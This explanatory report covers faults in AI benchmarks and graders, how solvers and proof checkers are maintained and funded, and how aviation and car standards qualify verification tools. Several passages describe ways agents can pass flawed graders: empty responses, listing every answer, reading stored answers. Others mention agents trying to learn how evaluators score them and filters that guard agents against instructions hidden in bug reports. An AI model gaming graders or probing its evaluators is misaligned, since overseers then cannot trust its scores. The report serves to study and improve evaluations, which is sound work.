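Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a benchmark that tests agents. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. Zhu and colleagues studied 17 widely used benchmarks, along with faults that other researchers had reported, and used what they learned to write a checklist. They then applied it to ten of the benchmarks and ran experiments to measure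 the faults they found. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

One of the ten, τ-bench, tests customer service agents. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer asks to change a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change, and the agent should refuse and leave the booking as it was. An agent that returns an empty response also leaves the booking unchanged, so the grader counts it as a success. This agent scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

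KernelBench, which asks agents to write small, fast programs for graphics processors, has a subtler fault. It compares each program's output with that of a correct program on random inputs, so a wrong program can pass if those inputs don't reveal the error. Zhu and colleagues give the example of ReLU, whose correct output is 0 for any negative input. If all the test inputs are negative, a program that ignores its input and always outputs 0 passes every test. A single positive input would expose it. Incomplete tests inflated KernelBench's correctness scores by 31 percentage points. KernelBench also left the correct answers in the graphics processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them.

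In the SWE-Lancer benchmark, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. WebArena, which has agents carry out tasks on websites, overstated performance by 5.2% because of how it matched text. Many graders check whether the agent's response contains the expected answer, so an agent may pass by listing every possible answer, or by writing "not refundable" when the expected answer is "refundable".

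### SWE-bench Verified: tests that reject correct code

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI programming. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the old code and has to write a fix. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model wasn't given. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while tests in the second set already pass on the old code and should still pass.

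OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. It gave the benchmark up less than two years later. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the original fix. One problem, from the project pylint, asks for better handling of type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 26 others, the tests check for things the task description doesn't mention. For example, one task describes a single bug in a function in the mathematics library SymPy, but its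 tests cover all three bugs that the original fix dealt with.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were hard for o3, so it overstates the error rate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 problems alone make up 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models had prior knowledge of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and in its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled it from a later release of the software. OpenAI also got models from Anthropic and Google to reproduce original fixes or the exact wording of tasks, which suggests that all of these models had seen parts of the benchmark in training.

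OpenAI's audit covered mainly problems that models fail, where overly strict tests turn up. It left out most of the problems that models pass, so it had less chance of finding tests that are too lenient. Earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite did examine passed problems. It found that agents had passed the tests without a correct fix on 5.2% of the problems, and that 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard were wrong as a result.

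### Lean benchmarks with false and empty statements

In Lean benchmarks for AI theorem provers, Lean's kernel checks that each proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement was translated correctly from ordinary mathematics. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used Lean benchmarks across 13 versions, with 10,318 problems in total. Its automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings.

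Most of these findings are warnings, largely because Lean gives every calculation an answer. For example, it defines both 2 divided by 0 and the square root of −1 as 0. The checker reports any place where this could matter unless it can prove it harmless. On one benchmark, ProverBench, a language model that reviewed the warnings in context dismissed 35% of them. The total also counts some problems more than once. For example, two versions of the benchmark miniF2F contain the same statements, so their 74 findings appear twice.

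The stronger figure is 398, the number of findings the checkers could certify mechanically, for instance with a counterexample. Of these, 208 are in ProverBench, and nearly all of those concern axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. If a problem file declares a statement as an axiom, a prover can "prove" that statement just by citing the axiom.

One problem in the FormalMath benchmark is true as originally stated but false in its Lean translation. The set M contains a² + 1 for every positive whole number a (2, 5, 10, 17, ...), and the set N contains b² − 4b + 5 for every positive whole number b (2, 1, 2, 5, 10, ...). The task is to prove that M is a proper subset of N, which is true because N contains everything in M plus the number 1. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, which can't be negative, so Lean replaces any negative result of a subtraction with 0. When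 b is 1, 2 or 3, b² − 4b becomes 0 and the formula gives 5. N then no longer contains 2, which is still in M, so the statement is false.

An early version of a CombiBench problem had the opposite defect and was trivial to prove. The problem concerns an endlessly repeating word whose shortest period is N letters. The Lean version expressed this as "no number smaller than N is a period of the word". But 0 is smaller than N, and 0 is a period of every word, because shifting a word by no letters leaves it unchanged. No word meets the condition, so the theorem is vacuous, and a prover can prove it whatever its conclusion is.

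Auditors also make mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a textbook exercise about linear maps as defective because the Lean version doesn't require a certain vector space to be finite-dimensional. But the Lean version, though more general than the textbook's, is still true, because the result also holds for infinite-dimensional spaces under the axiom of choice, which Lean's mathematical library accepts.

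Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested how such defects affect scores by giving two AI provers 20 statements with certified faults. Neither prover proved any. After the statements were corrected, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Impossible problems had lowered the scores, though the sample is tiny. On ProofNet, many faulty statements were easier than the originals, and correcting them lowered the provers' scores.

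In at least three cases, Lean's kernel never checked the proof. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean's front end could make a search command called `apply?` drop a theorem without an error message. An evaluation that treated the absence of an error as success then counted the theorem as proved. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had claimed three such proofs.

### What "checked in Lean" leaves open

The same gap affects research mathematics. The Xena blog recommends tests from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard for AI-generated Lean code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* sums them up as four questions: whether the code states what the paper states, whether it compiles, whether it uses only the axioms it should, and whether a second kernel agrees.

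Buzzard illustrates the first question with a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement with a sound kernel. A statement that is true but weaker than the real theorem is more likely to mislead, because it comes with a valid proof. The AI system Aristotle "solved" Paul Erdős's problem 124 by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that nobody had spotted the error until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

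Of the roughly 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code in October, Buzzard found about 38 whose code doesn't state the main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code for these papers proved their main theorems, but a reader who knows only that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume that it does.

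Even reading the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom managed to prove the theorem. That is reasonable for a classification, since a wrong entry in the list would probably make the theorem false, but it would be a bad argument for a theorem that might be vacuous.

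Artificial Wasteland, a small website, applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages overstated what the files proved.

Software can catch only some of these mismatches. *Beyond LLM Judge* describes a simple check for vacuous theorems, which replaces the conclusion with an unrelated one and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the conditions probably contradict each other. The check was added after a Lean statement of a formula about Fresnel integrals passed review, although its conditions could not all hold. The reviewing software had translated the statement back into ordinary language and judged it faithful.

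Checks of this kind are reliable when they flag a problem, but they rarely flag one. *ProofPatch* (2026) ran several on Lean statements that people had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Under the strictest criteria, the checks flagged 47 statements and were right about 45. They caught only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful ones, because most of the others were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, which only someone who reads the original problem can notice.

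### A head start in a cyber test

A fault in the environment can change what a score means even if the grader works. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The institute had deliberately left no way in, but it also disclosed a setup error. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes how this error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold in the network would.

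Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps had helped build the network and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed its design. A design review can't catch mistakes made during setup. OpenAI has described a similar case at Irregular, a company that tests its models, where a misconfiguration let models reach the public internet from an environment that should have been isolated.

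GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are still strong evidence that it can take over a hardened network from the inside, but weaker evidence that it can get in from the outside. The next version of the test will measure the two separately. The comparison with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, probably still holds, because Sol apparently had the same head start and failed every time.

A success in such a test deserves more trust than a failure, just as a verifier's two answers deserve different amounts of trust. An expert can check how a model broke into a network by reading the log of its commands, but a failure leaves nothing comparable to check. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, and the AI Security Institute has found that raising the limit on computing power changes the abilities it measures.

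Whether it is more dangerous to overstate or understate a model's ability therefore depends on the claim being tested. A lenient grader in a programming benchmark makes a product look better than it is. In a test of hacking ability, a grader that rejects successful attacks, or a task that nobody could solve, makes a dangerous model look safe.

### Testing the graders

Two cheap checks catch many of these faults. One is to run a null agent, which does nothing and should score zero. The other is to run a reference solution, which should get full marks. Zhu and colleagues recommend an automatic solver of this kind to show that a task is possible. Neither check is enough:

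| Fault | Would a null agent expose it? | Would a reference solution expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench accepts an empty response | Yes | No |
| ReLU tests use only negative inputs | Only if it returns zeros | No |
| pylint tests require an unmentioned name | No | No, because the original fix uses that name |
| A Lean statement is false | No | Yes, because no proof exists |
| A Lean statement is vacuous | No | No, because a valid proof exists |
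| Zero Energy gives too much access | No | No |

The pylint case needs a second correct solution by somebody who hasn't seen the first, while the ReLU case needs programs that are wrong in plausible ways. The check from *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) is the closest thing to a null agent for vacuous theorems, since a theorem is vacuous if its proof works for any conclusion.

Researchers can also use AI agents to look for flaws on purpose. The Lean proof in *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) originally assumed several results from the literature. If one of them had been false, the theorem could have been vacuous. The researchers had GPT-6 Astra spend several hours trying to prove more than they thought possible, because success would have suggested that the assumptions contained a contradiction. It didn't succeed, but it found wrong claims in two of the sources.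 The researchers then replaced the assumptions one by one with Lean proofs.

Human audits are still necessary, but they are expensive. OpenAI's 2024 review used three experts per problem and still missed the 82 flawed ones. Language models can help auditors choose which problems to read first. In a test on 92 problems with known labels, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real.

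Published transcripts let outsiders see how an agent got its score. A reader would notice at once, for example, that the τ-bench agent had given no response. Transcripts matter more now that agents have tried to find out how evaluators score them. The AI Security Institute offers two open-source tools for reading them, Inspect Scout and Transect.

Reruns by others catch faults that depend on one laboratory's setup. *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from the independent research group Epoch AI, labels the benchmark "Flawed" and uses only the 484 problems that the group has validated on its own computers. Reruns can require powerful hardware, though. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

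A public benchmark also loses value once models have trained on its answers. SMT solvers and proof checkers don't have this problem, because a public formula is still a good test of a solver. OpenAI now advises evaluators to password-protect their problems and write new problems privately. This keeps the answers out of training data, but it also excludes volunteers who might have noticed that a test required `get_annotation`. A private benchmark needs outside reviewers with access to the tasks, the scoring code and the transcripts. Without them, its users have to rely on the developer's claim that the grader works.

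## Who maintains the tools, and what they are paid for

Someone has to read each bug report, find the cause and release a fix. For most of these tools, a handful of researchers do that work, often with money given for another purpose.

### Z3: one company and one main author

Microsoft Research owns Z3 and releases it free under the permissive MIT licence. Open Hub, which tracks open-source projects, counted 43 code contributors in the year to November 2025, which put Z3 in the top 2% of projects by team size. But the work is very unevenly spread. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Z3Prover / z3* recorded 17,017 changes by 339 people up to July 2025, and its figures imply that one person made about 58% of them. That person is almost certainly Nikolaj Bjørner, who made 19 of the 29 changes in Z3's commit log (2026) for 31 July and 1 August 2026.

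Releases are irregular. Z3's Python package, *an efficient SMT solver library* (2026), had six releases in 2025 and 13 in 2026 up to 11 November. Five of the 2026 releases came within two weeks in February, and the next, version 5.0.0, came on 17 July.

Z3's *Release Notes* for version 5.0.0 list at least six soundness fixes alongside many new features. One fix, for issue 8023, concerned strings. The solver left out a rule that seemed redundant under its current assumptions, and didn't restore the rule when it later withdrew an assumption. GitHub numbers issues in order, and the February releases had already fixed issue 8208, so 8023 must have been open by then. Users of the official releases waited more than five months for the fix. A missing rule usually leads to a wrong "sat", which is less dangerous than a wrong "unsat".

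### cvc5: universities and many short grants

cvc5's *People* page, which has no date, names two project leaders, five senior technical leads and six current developers. All 13 work at universities, nine of them at Stanford or the University of Iowa. The paper that introduced cvc5, by Barbosa and colleagues, thanks 17 funders, including the US Air Force's research office, NASA, Amazon Web Services, Google and Meta.

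cvc5 has so many funders that it doesn't depend on any one of them, but somebody has to keep finding the next grant. On CVC4's *People* page, Cesare Tinelli, who co-leads the project, describes raising money from government agencies as part of the role. Most of the grants listed in *Cesare Tinelli's Research* are for particular projects with an end date, such as a 2018 to 2021 project for the US Navy's research office on removing unneeded code from applications.

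The US National Science Foundation (NSF) did fund upkeep in one case, giving $1.5 million to turn cvc5 from an academic project into a lasting open-source one. The work included clearing up old code, setting governance rules, and dealing with security concerns about how cvc5 produces and checks proofs. The award ran for two years and ended in August 2025.

### Lean: a non-profit with a five-year mission

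The Lean FRO (Focused Research Organization) is a non-profit that began in July 2023. According to Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* page, it has a five-year mission, which would end in mid-2028, and aims to make Lean self-sustaining. Lean's releases are much more regular than Z3's. De Moura (2026), in *The State of Lean*, counts 12 releases in 2025 and about 4,000 proposed code changes.

The Lean FRO's *About* page lists the Simons and Sloan foundations and the financier Alex Gerko among its supporters. Gerko gave $10 million in 2025, split equally between the Lean FRO and a separate initiative for Lean's mathematics library. The Lean FRO's share pays for one principal and four senior engineers to improve the user experience over three years. In July 2026 Amazon made the largest donation in the organisation's history. The Lean FRO doesn't state the amount, but it was presumably more than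 Gerko's $5 million. De Moura, who leads Lean's design, also works for Amazon, so Lean depends on the company for both funding and his work.

nanoda, the external checker that stopped most of the recent kernel exploits, is the work of one programmer, Chris Bailey. After the Collatz bug, the Lean FRO promised in *The Lean Language Reference* to invest in outside checkers as well as its own.

### Neural network verifiers and abandoned tools

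The leading neural network verifiers come from small university groups. Huan Zhang's group at the University of Illinois developed much of α,β-CROWN. NeuralSAT comes from George Mason University and the University of Virginia, and Marabou mainly from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Stanford. Clark Barrett, who co-leads the SMT solver cvc5 with Tinelli, also helped create Marabou, so SMT solvers and neural network verifiers partly depend on the same people.

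A group that size can easily move on to other work. Marabou did not compete in 2026, though its developers still use it inside PICID. Nobody has confirmed what caused its false proofs about vision transformers in 2023. Marabou replaced Reluplex, a 2017 verifier that its developers no longer maintain.

When developers replace a tool, bugs found after its final release stay in that release. For example, the CVC4 string bug that went unnoticed for almost four years was found only after CVC4's final release. The fix went into cvc5, but CVC4's website still offers downloads.

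Developers also abandon parts of a tool. In August 2025 Z3's developers deprecated z3str3, one of its string solvers, meaning they advise against using it and may remove it. Anyone whose verifier selects z3str3 by name has to read the release notes to learn this.

### Does anybody get credit for maintenance?

Researchers often complain that publishing and competitions bring them credit for new features and speed, but little for proof output, documentation or regression tests, which check that what used to work still does. This is mostly opinion, and the evidence is mixed.

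It is strongest for proof output, which takes time and earns no extra points at VNN-COMP.

The evidence about regression tests is only indirect. F* has relied on Z3 for years, but Z3's developers didn't set up a daily build of F* with the newest Z3 until about June 2026. A Copilot agent, an AI programming tool, wrote the daily build. The delay shows that the test wasn't a priority, but it doesn't show why.

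Open Hub found that comments make up 11% of Z3's code, against an average of 20% for C++ projects. That is weak evidence that Z3 is poorly documented, since comments are only one kind of documentation. By contrast, Gerko's gift to Lean pays partly for documentation tools.

Contrary to the complaint, good maintenance can also win academic prizes. The *Awards* page of Mathias Preiner, one of cvc5's senior technical leads, lists a 2026 test-of-time award for CVC4 and cvc5, a prize for a beginner's tutorial on SMT, and a distinguished paper award for introducing certificates to a hardware verification competition. But a prize for a tool that has lasted many years is little help to a doctoral student deciding this month whether to fix an old bug or write a new paper.

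### Hundreds of bug reports

For people who write fuzzers, bug reports are the publishable result. Winterer and collaborators alone filed an average of one a day for five years. In mid-2024, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Z3Prover / z3 issue stats* had indexed 481 Z3 issues, 89 of them from two accounts that appear to belong to the fuzzing researchers Maolin Sun and Zhendong Su.

Z3's developers coped well with this. Of the 323 issues from the year before that count, the ones they had closed took an average of nine days. That average excludes issues that were still open, which may have been the hardest.

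Bad bug reports also waste developers' time. Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025), in *Boosting Skeleton-Driven SMT Solver Fuzzing by Leveraging LLM to Produce Formula Generators*, another version of the Once4All paper, criticize fuzzers that let a language model write whole formulas because they sometimes lead to "nonsensical bug reports". They cite only one Z3 issue, so it is unclear how common the problem is. Their own precautions are a good model. They treated crashes at the same line of code as one bug, cut each formula down to the part that mattered, and held back similar cases until the developers had dealt with the first. Of their 45 reports, two were duplicates and developers rejected none as invalid.

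Even a genuine report can take a long time to investigate. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* (2025), examined 11 formulas on which Z3 behaved erratically, for instance by proving one version of a formula quickly and failing after a trivial change to it. Six of the failures came from bugs in Z3, and three fixes resolved all six. The work took a few months of training, then several person-days per formula. These cases were unusually difficult, and a crash that can be reproduced with a five-line formula takes far less time. But few people have that training, and a sponsor can't quickly hire more of them.

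### AI agents that report and repair

Z3's developers now get much of their help from AI. Copilot appears as author or co-author on 15 of the 29 changes from 31 July and 1 August 2026. Z3's README listed ten AI workflows in late July, including one that works through the issue backlog and one that analyses crashes.

In January the project had added an agent specifically for soundness bugs. Z3's *Soundness Bug Detector & Reproducer* (2026) tells the agent to extract the formula from a bug report, run Z3 on it with several settings, and post the findings. The agent may handle up to ten issues per run and must not attempt a fix. By late July the README no longer listed it among the workflows.

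Z3's *nseq Soundness bug* (2026), a report that Copilot drafted in March, shows why a person should read such work. It lists four formulas for which an experimental string solver wrongly answered "sat". One asks for a text that becomes "hello" when its first "e" changes to "a". Copilot was right that there is none, but its explanation was wrong and would have led a developer who followed it to look for the wrong bug. Copilot argued that changing an "e" to an "a" can't produce an "l", but the original text could already contain one. No such text exists because if the text has an "e", the result contains an "a", and "hello" doesn't. If the text has no "e", it stays the same and can't be "hello", which has one.

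Agents also write fixes. Z3 5.0.0 introduced finite sets. Within about ten days of its release, Copilot had fixed a soundness bug in the function that counts a set's elements. Z3 had accepted that the union of {1} and {2} could have only one element. The next release came on 16 August, so anyone who waited for an official version had the bug for a month. Philipp's agents found another error in the same function, a wrong "unsat" result.

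On 1 August an agent fixed a failure in Z3 that the F* build had exposed. Z3 had returned "unknown" for a formula that it used to prove. This was not a soundness bug, because Z3 had not given a wrong answer. The agent tried older versions until it found the cause, a new arithmetic shortcut that used up the time allowed for the proof. It switched the shortcut off by default and submitted the change for a maintainer to review. The fix was in Z3 about 14 hours after the version that had failed the test. Routine repairs like this used to take an expert's time.

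Security filters keep these agents from reading many of the reports that outsiders send. In Z3's *Workflow Suggestions* (2026), an agent that suggests improvements to the project's automation reported that a filter had blocked 33 items, most of them issues from people without approved status. Such filters presumably protect agents from malicious instructions hidden in a report.

### Fixed in an hour, or open for years

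Lean's developers had a fix for the Collatz bug an hour after the report. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes de Moura as saying that Breitner still reviewed the fix and suggested improvements before it was merged. But the exploit had already been public for three days. Brossard pointed out that the project had no security policy on GitHub and had not enabled private reporting there, so people who found a dangerous bug had no obvious way to tell the developers before making it public.

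Other work waits much longer. The Z3 agent that suggests improvements found outside contributions that had gone months or years without review, including number 3117 when the numbering had already passed 9,600. The agent attributed the delays to a small maintainer team. That explanation fits the commit figures, but it comes from the agent, not the maintainers.

If a bug isn't fixed, users can work around it. In *Do not use as const with Z3 due to soundness issue*, CBMC developer tautschnig proposed that CBMC, a verifier for C programs, stop using one of Z3's array features because it gave wrong results. The change protects CBMC's users only once they have the new version, and it doesn't help other programs that use the same feature.

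### Ways to pay for the work

Continuous fuzzing, which CAST offers, finds many bugs soon after a programmer introduces them, when they are easiest to fix, but somebody still has to act on the reports. In CAST's trial, developers fixed every bug they confirmed, but the trial lasted only 90 days.

Corporate sponsorship pays for people and can work well, as it has for Z3, which Microsoft has supported for many years. The risk is that Z3 depends heavily on one employer and one employee. If Microsoft stopped supporting it, the licence would let anyone continue the project, but few people know the code well enough. Lean has more sponsors, including Harmonic, an AI company that made its first donation in February 2026. Companies like Harmonic need Lean to be reliable because they use it to check their own systems' proofs, so their interests mostly match those of other users.

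Public money suits work that no company has a particular reason to fund. The NSF grant to cvc5 covered tasks that research grants usually leave out, but it lasted only two years, and people have relied on the software for much longer. Maintenance needs regular yearly funding, even in smaller amounts, more than a large one-time grant.

The Lean FRO is trying to reduce how much users have to trust its staff. In its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027, it aims to make external checking routine for every user.

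The Lean FRO plans six months at a time because it thinks its field moves too fast for yearly plans. The central item in this plan is the `lake check` command. The plan also includes a mode in which the ordinary build command skips the kernel and leaves all checking to `lake check`. This mode would make the difference between building and checking clearer, but anyone who forgot to run `lake check` would have a project that no kernel had checked.

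### Every tool in the chain has to be current

A fix protects only the people who install it. Lean FRO (2026) reports that more than 9,000 projects on GitHub depended on Lean by June 2026. Each project chooses its own version. As the Collatz exploit showed, anyone who uses an external checker has to keep the checker up to date as well.

Lean users have long found this awkward. In a 2025 discussion among Srinivas, Ullrich and colleagues, Harry Goldstein said his project used version 4.20.0 and could get a bug fix only by moving to a test version of 4.21.0. He noted that maintainers of other programming languages add such fixes to the current stable version. The Lean FRO did this for the two kernel bugs of July 2026, but only for version 4.32. VulnCheck lists every earlier version as affected, so projects on those versions have to upgrade, which may break their code. De Moura has promised that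 breaking changes will become rare after 2026.

Updating is harder still when one tool depends on another. *Blaster*, which lets Lean users call Z3, lists Lean 4.24.0 and Z3 4.15.2 as its tested versions. Someone who installs that pair gets a Lean kernel that accepts the Collatz exploit and a Z3 that lacks the soundness fixes of 2026. Blaster's developers say they may stay behind the latest Z3 because new versions can break things that used to work, and finding the cause often takes extensive research. Their caution is reasonable, but it means that a regression in Z3 can delay soundness fixes even for people who never encounter the regression. Daily tests like the F* build therefore help soundness even when they find only lost proofs, because users are more likely to install an update if they trust it not to break their work.

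## How aviation and other regulated industries accept a verification tool

Most users of a solver or a verifier can install any version they like, but a company that builds aircraft, cars or nuclear equipment has to satisfy a regulator or an outside assessor before a tool can take over a check that a safety standard requires. This process is called tool qualification, and aviation has some of the most detailed rules for it.

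### When a tool needs qualification

Developers of aircraft software normally follow DO-178C, a standard that sorts software by the worst effect a failure could have. A failure of level A software could cause a crash, while a failure of level D software would cause only minor trouble. The more serious the possible effect, the more reviews, analyses and tests the standard requires. Regulators accept DO-178C as a way of meeting the law, although it isn't a law itself. *AC 20-115C* (2013), a circular from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, asked companies that use DO-178C to satisfy every objective for their software's level, including any that apply from the standard's companion documents. These include DO-330, on tools, and DO-333, on formal methods such as mathematical proofs about programs.

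Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, says that a tool needs qualification if a company uses it to meet a DO-178C objective and nobody verifies its output. Qualification aims to provide confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process the tool replaces, according to DO-178C as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*.

The amount of evidence required depends on the harm a faulty tool could do. DO-178C uses three criteria to help assign a tool to one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding.

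| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2. The tool could miss an error, and the company uses its result to cut back other checks or development steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool could miss an error, but replaces only the check it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

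The table treats missing an error as much less serious than inserting one. That is reasonable as long as other checks remain, because a missed error does harm only if the developer made a mistake and nothing else catches it. It is less reasonable when a company drops those checks because a tool has reported "verified". Criterion 2 covers this case, but it never requires a level stricter than TQL-4.

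### One verifier, several levels

Suppose a company writes level A software that moves an aircraft's rudder. It has a verifier that can prove that no calculation in the program overflows or divides by zero. The level depends on what the company does with the proof:

- If engineers recheck every result by other means, the verifier needs no qualification.
- If the verifier replaces the engineers' own search for such errors, it needs TQL-5.
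- If the company also uses the proof as a reason to skip tests that feed extreme inputs to the software, it needs TQL-4. For level C software, TQL-5 would be enough.

TQL-4 takes considerably more paperwork than TQL-5. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, which answers industry questions about these standards, notes that a TQL-5 tool doesn't need development plans. From TQL-4 upwards, the forum adds, the company also has to supply a summary of the qualification work and an index identifying the exact configuration of the tool.

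The company may then have to qualify the tools it used to check the verifier. A fuzzer can miss an error in the verifier, though it can't introduce one. According to the forum's reading of DO-330, a fuzzer that supports a TQL-4 verifier needs TQL-5 if the company relies on its results. The company doesn't have to qualify the tools it uses to check a TQL-5 tool, so the requirement stops there. This is a practical compromise, and trust in the last tool depends on ordinary testing.

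### What the evidence shows

Companies usually buy much of the evidence from the tool's supplier as a qualification kit. MathWorks' *Tool Qualification* describes a kit with qualification plans, operational requirements, test cases and test procedures. The operational requirements are what users need from the tool, such as the language features it must handle and the errors it must find. The tests must show that the tool meets these requirements.

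A tool is therefore qualified only for a particular use. A company that has qualified a verifier to find overflows can't rely on it to prove that every loop ends. This restriction can help catch bugs, because a company that wanted to verify a network with average pooling would have to list that layer and test it. A good test would have exposed the auto_LiRPA bug, but one that kept the stride equal to the kernel size would have missed it.

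Qualification also applies only to a particular version of a tool. A company that wants to reuse earlier evidence carries out a change impact analysis, which Bhagat and Jingar (2013) explore in *Impact of DO-178C on Software Tool Qualification*. The company works out what has changed in the tool or in how it uses the tool, and what evidence it has to renew. The analysis would be short for cvc5's small finite-field fix if the company never uses finite fields, but it could take weeks for a major release of Z3.

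Companies that wanted to use proofs in place of tests used to have to justify formal methods as an "alternative method". NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* explains that DO-178C and DO-333 removed this obstacle. In return, a company has to justify both the soundness of its method and the assumptions behind the analysis. If a verifier treated a neural network as a function on real numbers, for example, the company would have to explain why rounding doesn't matter.

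DO-333 covers the soundness of the method, and DO-330 covers the program that carries it out. Kaestner and Ferdinand show how a supplier can connect the two for a static analyser, a tool that looks for errors in a program without running it. The supplier proves that the analyser's mathematical specification is sound, generates the code from it, tests the result, and documents the tool's development. Most open-source verifiers could not make as strong a case today.

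A tool can still pass qualification with a soundness bug. Z3 and CVC4 already had large test suites when fuzzers exposed their soundness bugs. A qualification kit is also a fixed set of tests, and it is unlikely to contain a case as odd as CVC4's string bug. Qualification is good evidence that somebody has tested the features a project needs, but only moderate evidence that the tool is sound.

Open-source tools can go through the process. Between 2014 and 2016, Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa did a trial qualification of Kind 2, an open-source model checker, for NASA. A model checker explores the states a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule. In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues describe two approaches. One was to write a full qualification package for Kind 2, and the other was to have Kind 2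 produce certificates, so that only the certificate checker would need qualification. NASA later paid for trial qualifications of two other tools, Java PathFinder and CodeHawk. No aircraft depended on any of these trials, and NASA paid for documents that volunteers would be unlikely to write.

### Industrial equipment and cars

DO-330 can be used in any industry, and AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 Tool Qualification Document* notes that each industry can set its own criteria for choosing a qualification level. But many industries have their own tool rules.

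IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, sorts software tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that ends up in the running program. T2 tools, such as verifiers, check the program and could miss an error, and T3 tools, such as compilers, could introduce one. The standard requires evidence that a T3 tool meets its specification, while for T2 it mainly requires an assessment of how far the project relies on the tool. As in DO-178C, the requirements are lighter for tools that can only miss errors.

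ISO 26262, the standard for cars, makes no such distinction. A company first determines whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error or leave one undetected. If either is possible, the company estimates how likely something else is to prevent or catch the fault. The result is a tool confidence level (TCL). TCL1 requires no qualification, and TCL3 requires the most. A verifier would be at TCL3 if nobody checked its "verified" results, but it could drop to TCL1 if a separate program checked a certificate for every result.

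This approach seems the best of the three for verifiers because it takes seriously the danger that a tool will wrongly report "verified", and it rewards users who guard against that error. However, it relies on the company's own estimate of how well its other checks work. Lampka (2026), an engineer at the chip maker NXP, gave a talk about meeting these requirements called *When Tools Become Safety Risks*, which suggests that even specialists don't find them routine.

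### CompCert: a proof that regulators could use

The C compiler CompCert is the clearest case of a machine-checked proof helping a tool through qualification. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) report in *CompCert* that the proof took 100,000 lines of Coq and six person-years. CompCert translates a program in 20 passes. The proof covers the passes between parsing and assembly code, and shows that the compiled program does only what the source program allows.

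The guarantee doesn't cover programs with undefined behaviour, meaning operations for which the C standard sets no requirements. Suppose a program writes to the third element of a two-element array. The compiled program might overwrite other data and crash, or CompCert might delete the write because the value is never used. Both outcomes are consistent with the proof. Users therefore need another tool to show that their program has no undefined behaviour.

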